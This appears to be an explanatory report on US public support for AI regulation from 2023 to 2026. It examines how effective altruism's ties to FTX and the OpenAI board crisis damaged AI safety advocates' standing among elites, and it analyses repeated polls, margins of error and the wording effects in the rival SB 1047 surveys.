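# Public support for AI regulation and the damaged reputation of AI safety advocates in the United States

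## The advocates, their critics and the public majority

AI safety advocates are people and groups who press for rules to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. In the United States they include research nonprofits, policy groups in Washington, some AI company employees and, more recently, donors who back candidates for Congress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley was founded in 2000, and by 2024 its leaders had concluded that further AI development would by default end in human extinction. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco opened in 2022. In May 2023 it published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by hundreds of professors and the leaders of major AI companies.

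From 2023 on, pollsters found that most Americans, Republicans as well as Democrats, wanted rules of roughly the kind the advocates were asking for. Over the same years, the advocates lost trust and access among the people who would decide whether such rules passed: technology executives and investors, elected officials and their staff, policy experts, funders and journalists ("elites", for short). Their reputation suffered largely because many of them had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that had become associated with two scandals: the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 and the failed dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive a year later.

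### How effective altruism came to pay for AI safety work

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. It took its name in 2011, when several separate groups were starting to merge. One evaluated charities. Another urged people to pledge part of their income and to choose careers by the good they could do. A third, which included the Berkeley institute under its earlier name, worried about machines that might one day become smarter than humans. Concern about AI was therefore part of the movement more or less from the start.

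Effective altruism's method for choosing causes also favoured AI safety. Effective altruists commonly rate a problem by its importance (how much good solving it would do), its tractability (how much of it extra money or effort would solve) and its neglectedness (how little others already spend on it). Anyone who thinks that AI might end human life will rate the problem as enormously important, and it was neglected in the 2010s because few people worked on it. Its tractability was doubtful, but under this method a problem can be important enough to justify work that is unlikely to succeed.

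The money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The organisation that advises them, Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, had directed more than $4 billion in grants by June 2025. AI is only one of its many causes, which include malaria, lead poisoning and farm animal welfare, but the organisation is a leading funder of research on keeping AI systems under control. It has also paid for policy work, including at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. The movement supplied staff too, since its careers advisers steered able graduates towards the problems it ranked highest. Although EA groups are a small part of American charity, they make up a large part of the small field of AI safety. Damage to the movement's reputation was likely to hurt the groups it had funded, whether or not they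 had done anything wrong.

### FTX and the OpenAI board

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was a major donor to the effective altruism movement. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year (Fortune, 2022). By September the fund's managers said they had awarded $160 million. They had promised $10 million to a startup working on a universal Covid vaccine and $7.5 million to the website Our World in Data, and they gave substantial sums to groups that promote effective altruism. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*, an entry on the movement's own website, five people ran the fund, including William MacAskill, one of the movement's best-known philosophers. The entry puts the grants at around $100 million rather than $160 million.

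The FTX Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, as FTX fell apart. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) quotes their open letter, in which they said they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The fraud had nothing to do with AI, but the advocates' ties to FTX through donors and personnel were enough for critics to associate them with it.

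A nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and could dismiss its chief executive without asking the investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By 20 November, 745 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped to remove Altman. Microsoft, which owned a minority stake, offered Altman a job. He returned to OpenAI on 22 November, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat.

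Why the board acted is still disputed. Helen Toner, a director, said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's few formal safety processes. Lawyers hired by the new board had concluded in March that his behaviour "did not mandate removal". Safety was part of the quarrel but probably not all of it. But the directors who were not employees all had EA connections, as VentureBeat reported in early 2024, and the firing put the movement in headlines around the world. An executive who did not follow the details could easily conclude that a few effective altruists had nearly emptied the best-known AI company in America over a weekend.

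VentureBeat's reporter also asked people in the industry and in Washington about effective altruism's influence on AI policy. By then the press had traced the movement's money through think tanks and congressional offices, and Politico had quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called the funders "an epic infiltration". Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, denied that large language models threaten human existence and disliked a philosophy that gives moral cover to amassing personal wealth. Ian Bremmer, head of the political-risk firm Eurasia Group, complained that once people consider the end of the world a realistic possibility, every other risk seems trivial.

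The most telling interview was with Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department. Beall thought the risks were clear and wanted safeguards, but he stressed that Pentagon officials had taken up the subject well before any "self-promoted 'effective altruists'" arrived in Washington. He accepted much of the case for rules while distancing himself from its best-known proponents, as one would expect if the damage to the advocates' reputations had not reduced support for the rules. A handful of interviews, one of them with a commercial rival, cannot show how common his attitude was.

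### Popular rules

In August 2023, nine months after FTX collapsed and three months before the OpenAI crisis, YouGov polled voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation. 82% of them said they did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, 72% preferred to slow AI development down, and 56% said they would support a federal agency to regulate it. The figures appear in *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, a compilation by Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for such rules. Both groups had an interest in showing strong public support.

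That suspicion is harder to sustain for the best-known poll of 2025, which Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group mainly concerned with American strength in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. In the same poll, 79% of adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup did not ask which rules respondents had in mind.

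YouGov and Gallup asked different questions, so their results cannot show a trend. They do show large majorities both before and after the OpenAI crisis, at a time when many of the people who could have turned public opinion into law were keeping their distance from the advocates.

### Support, salience, intensity and leverage

Polls measure support for AI regulation as the share of respondents who choose the pro-regulation answer. How much that support matters in politics depends on other things.

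Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, especially when they vote. Suppose a town of 1,000 voters is considering a ban on leaf blowers before nine in the morning, and a poll finds 800 in favour, 100 opposed and 100 with no view. Support is 80%, but salience is low, because at the next council election most of the 800 will choose candidates based on property taxes and the school, without thinking about the ban.

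Intensity is how strongly a person holds a view and how much they will do about it. The 100 opponents, mostly landscapers who would lose two hours' work a day, come to every meeting and call councillors at home. A voter can feel strongly about an issue of low salience. A nurse on night shifts may hate the noise but still vote based on hospital funding.

Suppose a councillor wants to keep her seat, and 10 of the 800 supporters would vote against her for blocking the ban, while 40 of the 100 opponents would vote against her for passing it. She would lose 10 votes by blocking a rule that eight in ten residents want, and 40 by passing it. The landscapers have political leverage, which is the ability to make officials act, or refrain from acting, because they fear the consequences of doing otherwise. The supporters would match them only if one in twenty of the 800, instead of one in eighty, cared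 enough to switch their vote. An outside group could bring that about without changing anyone's opinion on leaf blowers, by reminding enough of the 800 how she voted.

### Two claims

The elite claim is that the reputational damage had its effect only through elites. On this view, officials, funders and executives heard about effective altruism, FTX and the OpenAI board, cared about them and kept away from the advocates, while ordinary voters noticed little and went on favouring the rules. The shallow-support claim is that public support was broad but, through 2025, too shallow to move politicians. The two claims depend on each other, because if voters had been pressing hard for AI rules, a Senate aide's opinion of effective altruism would have mattered much less.

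A fall in public support after either scandal would count against the elite claim if it were larger than the usual variation between polls. The August 2023 poll came too late to detect any fall caused by FTX, so the OpenAI crisis is the better test. An experiment would be better still, in which researchers described the same rule to two randomly chosen groups, mentioned its EA backers to only one, and checked whether that group liked the rule less. Elections can also provide evidence if attacks on a candidate's EA connections lose votes. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026 after heavy spending of AI money on both sides, and the reasons for his defeat are relevant.

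The claim about elites could also be wrong because the scandals had too little effect. Companies that would bear the cost of the rules had reason to fight them regardless of what anyone thought of Bankman-Fried. If officials turned the advocates away because of industry lobbying, FTX was at most a convenient argument to use against them.

The claim that public support for AI regulation is shallow would be weakened by evidence that lawmakers changed their votes before 2026 for fear of the public. A possible example is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote on 1 July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. If senators voted this way because they feared voters, the claim is wrong or needs narrowing, but if state officials and organised groups persuaded them, the vote doesn't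 contradict it.

Evidence that voters ranked AI among their chief concerns before 2026 would also count against the claim. Even in late October 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarized the polls as showing that the public was wary of AI but did not yet rank it high among the issues that decide votes. Days later, over half of voters called AI data centers a major factor in their choice, though not the most crucial one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the results as an apparent mandate to act on AI, but found it uncertain what form that mandate took. The uncertainty is fair, because a voter can object to a nearby data center without thinking about the loss of human control over AI.

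The lack of a federal AI law could reflect shallow public support for regulation, or strong support that was blocked in the Senate. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out that a determined opponent can stop or dilute a bill far more easily than advocates can pass it, because a bill must pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then avoid a veto. Better evidence is whether individual lawmakers changed position when voters pressed them, and whether those who did not change faced political consequences.

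### Timeline, November 2022 to November 2026

The dates of the federal measures from 2025 on are those that Broadband Breakfast gives.

- 10 November 2022: The Future Fund's team resigns as FTX collapses.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 17–22 November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, who returns five days later.
- March 2024: The inquiry into the dismissal ends, and Altman rejoins OpenAI's board.
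- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- August 2025: Opponents of strict AI rules launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with technology money behind it.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order that directs a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.
- 20 March 2026: The White House proposes a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI.
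- June 2026: Alex Bores loses his primary in New York.
- 23 July 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduce the FRONTIER Act, a bill on developers of the largest AI models.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.

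## What repeated polls show from 2023 to 2026

Only polls that repeat a question in the same words to the same kind of sample can show whether support for AI rules dropped after the FTX collapse or the OpenAI board crisis. Many poll results have been published, but relatively few come from polls like these.

Support for more regulation of the AI industry rose by 14 points between February 2023 and September 2024. YouGov asked the same question in both months, and the share of respondents who wanted the industry "much more" or "somewhat more" regulated rose from 58% (*Regulation of Industries*, 2023) to 72% (*Regulation of Industries*, 2024). In May 2023, YouGov asked 1,500 adults a different question, whether the government should regulate AI heavily, somewhat or not at all, and 72% chose one of the first two answers (Science & Enterprise, 2023). Comparing the May and September 2024 figures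 would wrongly suggest that support had not changed. The May question was easier to agree with, since somebody content with the existing rules could still favour regulating AI "somewhat".

### How large a change must be

Suppose that 72% of American adults want more regulation of AI, and that a pollster interviews 1,000 of them at random. The share in the sample who say so will usually differ slightly from 72%. The standard error measures the typical size of this sampling error and equals √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of interviews. Here it is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points. About 95 in 100 such samples will land within 1.96 standard errors, or 2.8 percentage points, of the true share.

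Each of the two polls in a comparison has its own sampling error, and one may be too high while the other is too low. If each has a standard error of 1.4 points, the standard error of the difference is √(1.4² + 1.4²), or 2.0 points, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 3.9 points. For a question that splits the public evenly, the margin is 4.4 points. So chance could easily account for a difference of less than about 4 points between two polls of 1,000 people.

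Pollsters give more weight to the answers of groups they reached too rarely, and uneven weights make the results less precise. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a "design effect" (the measure of this loss of precision) of 1.67, which means that its 1,320 interviews carry about as much information as 790 from a simple random sample. With similar weights, the 4-point threshold for two polls of 1,000 rises to 5 or 6 points.

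Annenberg asked in February and March 2026, and again in June and July, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share answering "too little" rose from 65.4% to 67.9%, but the 95% interval for that 2.5-point change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2, so opinion may not have moved. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, answers shifted by 3.4 points towards "too little", but that interval also includes zero, if only just. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, far outside the margin of error, so the survey could evidently detect a real change in opinion.

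This arithmetic accounts only for random sampling error. YouGov and some other pollsters draw respondents from online panels of volunteers, who may differ from people who don't join such panels. But much of that bias should cancel out when comparing polls that one pollster conducted with the same method.

### Demand for more regulation

The YouGov series shows the largest change. YouGov gave each respondent a random selection of industries and asked whether each should be regulated more, less or the same as now. The AI question went to 874 people in February 2023 and 1,124 in September 2024. Between the two polls, the share who wanted more regulation of AI rose 14 points, well above the roughly 5 points that sampling error could explain given YouGov's weights. The share who wanted "much more" rose from 33% to 49%. Hardly any of the growth came from people who had been unsure, as their share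 fell only from 16% to 14%. The share who wanted no change halved to 8%, and the share who wanted less regulation halved from 10% to 5%.

YouGov (2024) found that support for more regulation had barely changed since 2023 for most industries other than AI. The largest change outside AI was an 11-point fall for professional sports. A general swing towards regulation, or a change in who joined YouGov's panel, should have affected the other industries too. AI replaced pharmaceuticals as the industry that the largest share of Americans wanted regulated more.

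The rise then stopped. In YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025), conducted in late August, 50% wanted AI much more regulated and 21% somewhat more. Only about 550 people were asked the AI question that time, so the one-point difference from 2024 is consistent with a true change of up to 6 points in either direction.

In April 2025, 69% of respondents to Quinnipiac University's live telephone poll said the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI. In March 2026, 74% said so, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The increase is just above the 4.2 points needed to count as a rise, if the first poll was about as precise as the second. A fall in the share with no opinion, from 16% to 13%, could account for three of the five points. Worry about AI, which might have driven the demand for regulation, grew much more over the same eleven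 months. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points, to 55%, and the share who expected it to cut jobs rose by 14, to 70%.

Unlike other pollsters, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland has respondents read a briefing and weigh arguments for and against each proposal before they choose. Its two questionnaires (Program for Public Consultation, 2024, 2025) introduce AI with several of the same sentences. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that support for a government test before certain AI programs go into use was 81% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Support for government audits went from 77% to 78%, and support for making companies disclose their training data went from 72% to 74%. All three count as steady because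 none changed by more than about 3 points.

Two other proposals lost ground. Support for banning deepfakes (fake but realistic images, audio or video) from campaign advertisements fell from 84% to 80%, and support for a treaty against weapons that choose and fire on targets without human control fell from 81% to 74%. The programme polled 3,610 registered voters in February 2024 but 1,202 adults, registered or not, in the summer of 2025, and registered voters may be more likely to support such proposals. But support for audits did not change between the two samples, and the change of sample alone is unlikely to explain a 7-point fall. Of the proposals in the survey, the treaty comes closest to a rule about losing control of AI, while the tests and audits apply to more ordinary software that helps decide on loans, medical treatment or jobs.

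Pew Research Center's polls leave it unknown whether Americans became less worried that AI regulation would not go far enough. The share who worried more about this than about too much regulation was 67% in 2023, according to Governing (2023), a magazine for state and local officials, and 58% in 2024. A real nine-point fall over a period that included the OpenAI crisis would weaken the elite claim, but the two figures may not be comparable. The 2023 question concerned generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, and Pew appears to have put it only to people who had heard of ChatGPT, who were probably following the subject more closely than everybody else. Respondents in 2023 also presumably had to pick a side, because Governing reports that 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats feared too much regulation, which leaves almost nobody unsure. If the 2024 question allowed them not to pick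 a side, that alone could account for much of the gap.

A second Pew question is more comparable over time, but it measures confidence in the government rather than support for regulation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Democrats and Republicans each moved much more than the total, in opposite directions. People can want more regulation while doubting that this government will do it well, so the drop in confidence is not evidence that support for regulation fell.

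### Concern about AI

Concern about AI has the longest polling record. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in the summer of 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Nearly all of the increase came in the first eight months after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, and the share has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

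Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the effective altruism movement, found a similar pattern when it asked people how much they worried about the impact of AI on their lives and on society. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) compared four rounds, from April 2023, June 2023, July to September 2024, and February to April 2025. It estimated the chance that a random person from the latest round was more worried than a random person from an earlier one, with 0.5 meaning no difference. The figure was 0.59 against April 2023 and 0.57 against June 2023, but only 0.51 against the 2024 round, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.52. Worry therefore rose between 2023 and 2024 and then almost stopped rising. Rethink Priorities wanted another round before calling this a plateau, and Pew's flat results up to mid-2026 suggest that it was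 one.

In the 2025 round, most adults were not very worried, with 37% worried "only a little bit" and 19% not at all. That same year, seven in ten told YouGov that AI needed more regulation.

Other pollsters found different trends over the last two years. According to YouGov (2025), the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, while Pew's measure did not change. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that in Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The pollsters asked different enough questions (about feelings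 toward AI in daily life, its expected effect on society, and whether it does more harm than good) that all of their results could be right.

| Question | Dates | Sample and mode | Sponsor | Result | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI industry should be more regulated | Feb 2023; Sept 2024; Aug 2025 | 874, 1,124 and about 550 adult citizens; volunteer web panel | YouGov | 58%, 72%, 71% | Rising to 2024, then steady |
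| Quinnipiac University: government not doing enough to regulate AI | Apr 2025; 19–23 Mar 2026 | 1,397 adults in 2026; live telephone calls | Quinnipiac University | 69%, 74% | Rising, narrowly |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: government has done too little | 17 Feb–20 Mar and 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,330 and 1,320 adults; random-sample panel, mostly online | University of Pennsylvania | 65%, 68% | Steady |
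| Program for Public Consultation: government test before use | Feb 2024; 30 July–7 Aug 2025 | 3,610 registered voters, then 1,202 adults; volunteer web panels | University of Maryland | 81%, 79% | Steady |
| Pew: regulation will not go far enough | 2023; 2024 | Probably only people who knew of ChatGPT in 2023; Pew's panel | Pew Research Center | 67%, 58% | Unknown |
| Gottfried and colleagues: little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 2024; 17–23 Feb 2026 | 5,119 adults in 2026; Pew's panel | Pew Research Center | 62%, 67% | Rising |
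| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | Nov 2021; Dec 2022; then every summer, 2023–2026 | 3,488 adults in 2026; Pew's panel, mostly online | Pew Research Center | 37%, 38%, 52%, 51%, 50%, 52% | Rising in 2023, then steady |
| Jamie E and Moss: worry about AI's impact | Apr and June 2023; July–Sept 2024; Feb–Apr 2025 | 4,890 adults in 2024 and about 5,600 in 2025 | Rethink Priorities | "A fair amount": 27% in 2024, 29% in 2025 | Rising to 2024, then close to steady |
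| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 2023; 2025; 2026 | Adults; Gallup's panel | Bentley University and Gallup | 40%, 31%, 39% | Fell, then rose again |
| YouGov: negative effect on society | Dec 2024; Mar, Apr and June 2025 | Adults; YouGov's panel | YouGov | 34%, 40%, 41%, 47% | Rising |
| Balara: extremely or very worried | Two years earlier; 12–15 Dec 2025 | 1,001 registered voters in 2025; telephone and web | Fox News | 56%, 63% | Rising |

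All of these interviews ended by 19 July 2026, so none of the series can show what the autumn campaign did to opinion.

### Polls that asked only once

Many of the percentages that campaigners quote most come from questions with no earlier results for comparison. For example, in Gallup's 2025 poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% favored keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly. Vigers and Lall also report that 97% wanted AI safety to be subject to some rules, but only 54% wanted the government to write the rules for private companies. About as many wanted companies to write them together. On testing, 72% wanted independent experts to do it and 48% wanted the government to.

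In a December 2025 Fox poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters were split on who should oversee AI, with 28% naming the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that by May 2026, 40% said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% said it was very urgent.

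The highest support for specific safety rules appears in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the survey company Verasight. Verasight interviewed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June and published the results on 13 July 2026. It found that 89% favoured making companies disclose the safety tests of their most powerful systems, 89% favoured independent review before release, and 80% favoured a federal power to block a risky system. These proposals are closer to what the advocates want than anything in the Maryland series.

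Gallup's 80% in 2025 and Verasight's 89% in 2026 come from questions too different to show growth. Gallup let people say they were unsure, and 11% did, whereas Verasight's four answers to the disclosure question add up to 100% with no unsure group. Gallup also made respondents give up some speed in exchange for safety, while Verasight asked for no such tradeoff. YouGov's *AI* (2026) reports 48% for "much more" regulation in the spring of 2026, close to the 50% of the previous August, but it does not extend the series on industries because its question named AI itself, without a list of other industries.

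### After FTX and after the OpenAI crisis

Concern about AI did not fall after FTX collapsed in November 2022, but what happened to support for regulation is unknown, because no pollster asked the same question about it shortly before the collapse and shortly after. Pew put concern at 38% in interviews from 12 to 18 December 2022, which began on the day Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried, compared with 37% a year earlier. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they were. In January and February 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (2023) surveyed 4,000 Americans and reported an 8% increase since 2018 in agreement that AI needs careful management. A Monmouth University poll from about the same time, summarised in *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman,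 2023), found that 55% thought AI could eventually threaten human existence, up from 44% in 2015. Because these two comparisons start in 2018 and 2015, opinion could have risen and fallen considerably in between.

Several polls were repeated before and after the OpenAI crisis. In Pew's polls, concern was 52% in August 2023 and 51% in August 2024, a smaller difference than the roughly 2.5 points needed to show a real change if the earlier polls were as precise as the latest one. Demand for regulation rose 14 points in YouGov's polls between February 2023 and September 2024, and Rethink Priorities found more worry in the summer of 2024 than in June 2023. Gallup's question about harm is the exception, with a nine-point fall between 2023 and 2025. Growing familiarity with chatbots seems a likelier cause of that fall than the safety movement's damaged reputation. If that damage had made people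 less afraid of AI, Pew and Rethink Priorities should have found a similar fall over much the same period, and they did not.

So the majority for regulation did not shrink over the period in which the advocates' reputation suffered most. That is good evidence against a large and lasting effect on the public, but weaker evidence against a small or brief one. YouGov's interviews came nine months before the crisis and ten months after it, so they would have missed a dip in support in December 2023 that recovered by spring. Support might also have risen further without the scandal.

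A small loss of support would be nearly impossible to see in polls. If one voter in ten connected the quarrel at OpenAI with AI rules, and one in five of those stopped supporting the rules as a result, support would fall by 2 points, which is too little to detect even with Pew's large samples.

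## How far the majority depends on the question

Asking the same question repeatedly shows whether opinion has changed, but not whether the wording is fair. If the wording inflates support for regulation, it will do so in both 2023 and 2026, and support will look steady at a level that is too high. California provided a good test of the effect of wording in the summer of 2024, when supporters and opponents of an AI safety bill each polled the state's voters and got opposite results.

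### How people answer a pollster

To answer a survey question, people have to understand it, recall whatever seems relevant, form a judgement and fit that judgement to one of the answers on offer. Most do this in a few seconds. A man asked whether he supports safety tests for advanced AI may take "advanced AI" to mean the chatbot on his phone. He will probably think of the last thing he heard about the subject, which may be a sentence in the question itself. If he is mildly in favour and the only options are "support" and "oppose", the poll counts him the same as someone who strongly supports the tests.

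The political scientist Philip Converse showed in 1964 that people can answer survey questions without holding real opinions. He used a survey that had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. So many people changed sides between interviews, and with so little pattern, that Converse concluded that a minority held real opinions and the rest answered as if tossing a coin. Political scientists call an answer from someone who had no settled opinion before being asked a non-attitude.

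AI regulation ought to produce many non-attitudes, or answers from people without a settled view, because it is technical and was until recently remote from most people's lives. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Some of the 27% may consider extinction distant or unavoidable, but many had probably never thought about it before. Random answers alone cannot produce an 80% majority, because they pull results towards an even split. But people without a settled view are easy to influence, and the question itself can influence them.

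Agreement bias is the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. Researchers can measure it by asking people to rate both a statement and its opposite, as the AIMS survey of 1,099 American adults did in mid-2023 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports an average answer of 4.90 to "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and 3.40 to the same sentence with "oppose". Consistent answers would make the two averages add up to 8, because someone who gives 6 to one statement should give 2 to the other. They add up to 8.30, so if the bias is equally strong for both statements, it raised each average by about 0.15. Without the bias, average support would be about 4.75, which is 0.75 above the neutral point of 4 instead of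 0.90. Agreement bias would then explain about a sixth of the public's lean towards slowing AI.

Open-ended questions avoid agreement bias and leading answer choices. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 adults gave spoken answers to a question about how they felt about artificial intelligence in general. The question did not mention rules, yet a lack of regulation was among the most common worries, along with job loss and misinformation, so at least some of the demand for regulation exists before a pollster brings it up.

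Results also depend on who answers. Some members of the opt-in panels mentioned earlier join for the small payments and click through without reading, so polls that recruit differently are a useful check. In October 2026 the University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely voters in the state. Nearly seven in ten, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats, said that the US government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026). The Annenberg survey described earlier, which uses a random-sample panel, also found majorities in both parties who thought the government had done too little, according to Weingarten's *Most Americans say government regulates AI ‘too little,’ survey shows* (2026). Opt-in panels evidently did not create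 the majority, although they may enlarge it.

### One California bill and its rival polls

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group behind the 2023 statement on extinction, among the bill's co-sponsors. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and urged legislators to vote against it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) records descriptions of the bill ranging from "light-touch" to "authoritarian" and attributes part of the dispute to possible misreadings of the text.

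The Action Fund commissioned a poll in May 2024 that found 77% support, The American Prospect reported. A memo titled *California Likely Voter Survey*, which is probably the write-up of that poll, adds that 55% supported the proposal strongly. The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) polled 1,000 Californians on 9 July and found 59% in support of the bill and 20% opposed. Five weeks later, the firm Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters for the Chamber and found 28% in support and 46% opposed, according to Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024). The margin had moved from 39 points in favor to 18 points against, a change far too large for sampling error to explain.

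The AI Policy Institute then agreed on a wording with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. They polled 1,018 likely voters on 13 and 14 September. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

| What voters read | AI Policy Institute, July | Rosenblatt, August | AI Policy Institute with Ball, September |
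|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests, and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken proper precautions | Create a state agency to determine how AI models can be developed | Require safety protocols, audits and certification; create a state board; let the Attorney General sue |
| Who would bear the cost | Companies that develop advanced AI | Small startups, which might pay tens of millions in fines for not following the orders of state bureaucrats | Developers of large AI models |
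| Case for the bill | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the state must make sure that developers take care | None | Much the same as in July |
| Case against | The bill would harm innovation; its supporters are scaremongering; red tape would drive companies away and hurt small and open-source developers | Burdensome rules would drive companies, investment and jobs out of the state | The bill could concentrate power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI, which helps competition and safety research |
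| Support and opposition | 59% and 20% | 28% and 46% | 62% and 25% |

Bold Decision's voters had also just read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The poll did not mention any danger that the bill was meant to prevent. It gave them several reasons to oppose SB 1047 and none to support it, but more than a quarter supported it.

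No pollster tested the phrases one at a time, but the July survey offers some clues because it asked about parts of the bill separately. Safety measures against dangerous capabilities had 74% support and 5% opposition. A new state division to oversee compliance had 53% support and 13% opposition, with 34% unsure. Even in a friendly questionnaire, support for a new agency was about 20 points lower, though mostly because more people were unsure. When the institute described penalties as liability for catastrophic harms caused by large models, 70% supported them. Bold Decision described them as fines on small startups for disobeying bureaucrats, although the bill was aimed at the most powerful models, which few small startups build.

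Support for the bill stayed above 60% in the September poll, even though the wording included a new state board, lawsuits by the Attorney General and an opponent's arguments. The August result is therefore more likely due to the phrases about startups, bureaucrats and lost jobs, together with the lack of any stated reason for the law. Rosenblatt's summary nevertheless describes voters as greatly concerned that laws like SB 1047 would hurt innovation and jobs. None of the five published questions measures that concern, but the wording of one suggests it to voters.

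A Democratic strategist told The American Prospect that the institute's July question was "much fairer" than the Chamber's. It was, but it was not neutral. Few people will oppose "appropriate precautions", and the opponents' case included an accusation of scaremongering, which is a weak argument. When Ball's arguments were used instead, opposition rose by five points and support did not fall. This is the best evidence that the institute's phrasing alone did not produce the majority for the bill. Another survey, in the AI Policy Institute's *Poll*, found 65% for the bill as written and 25% against while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was lobbying over it.

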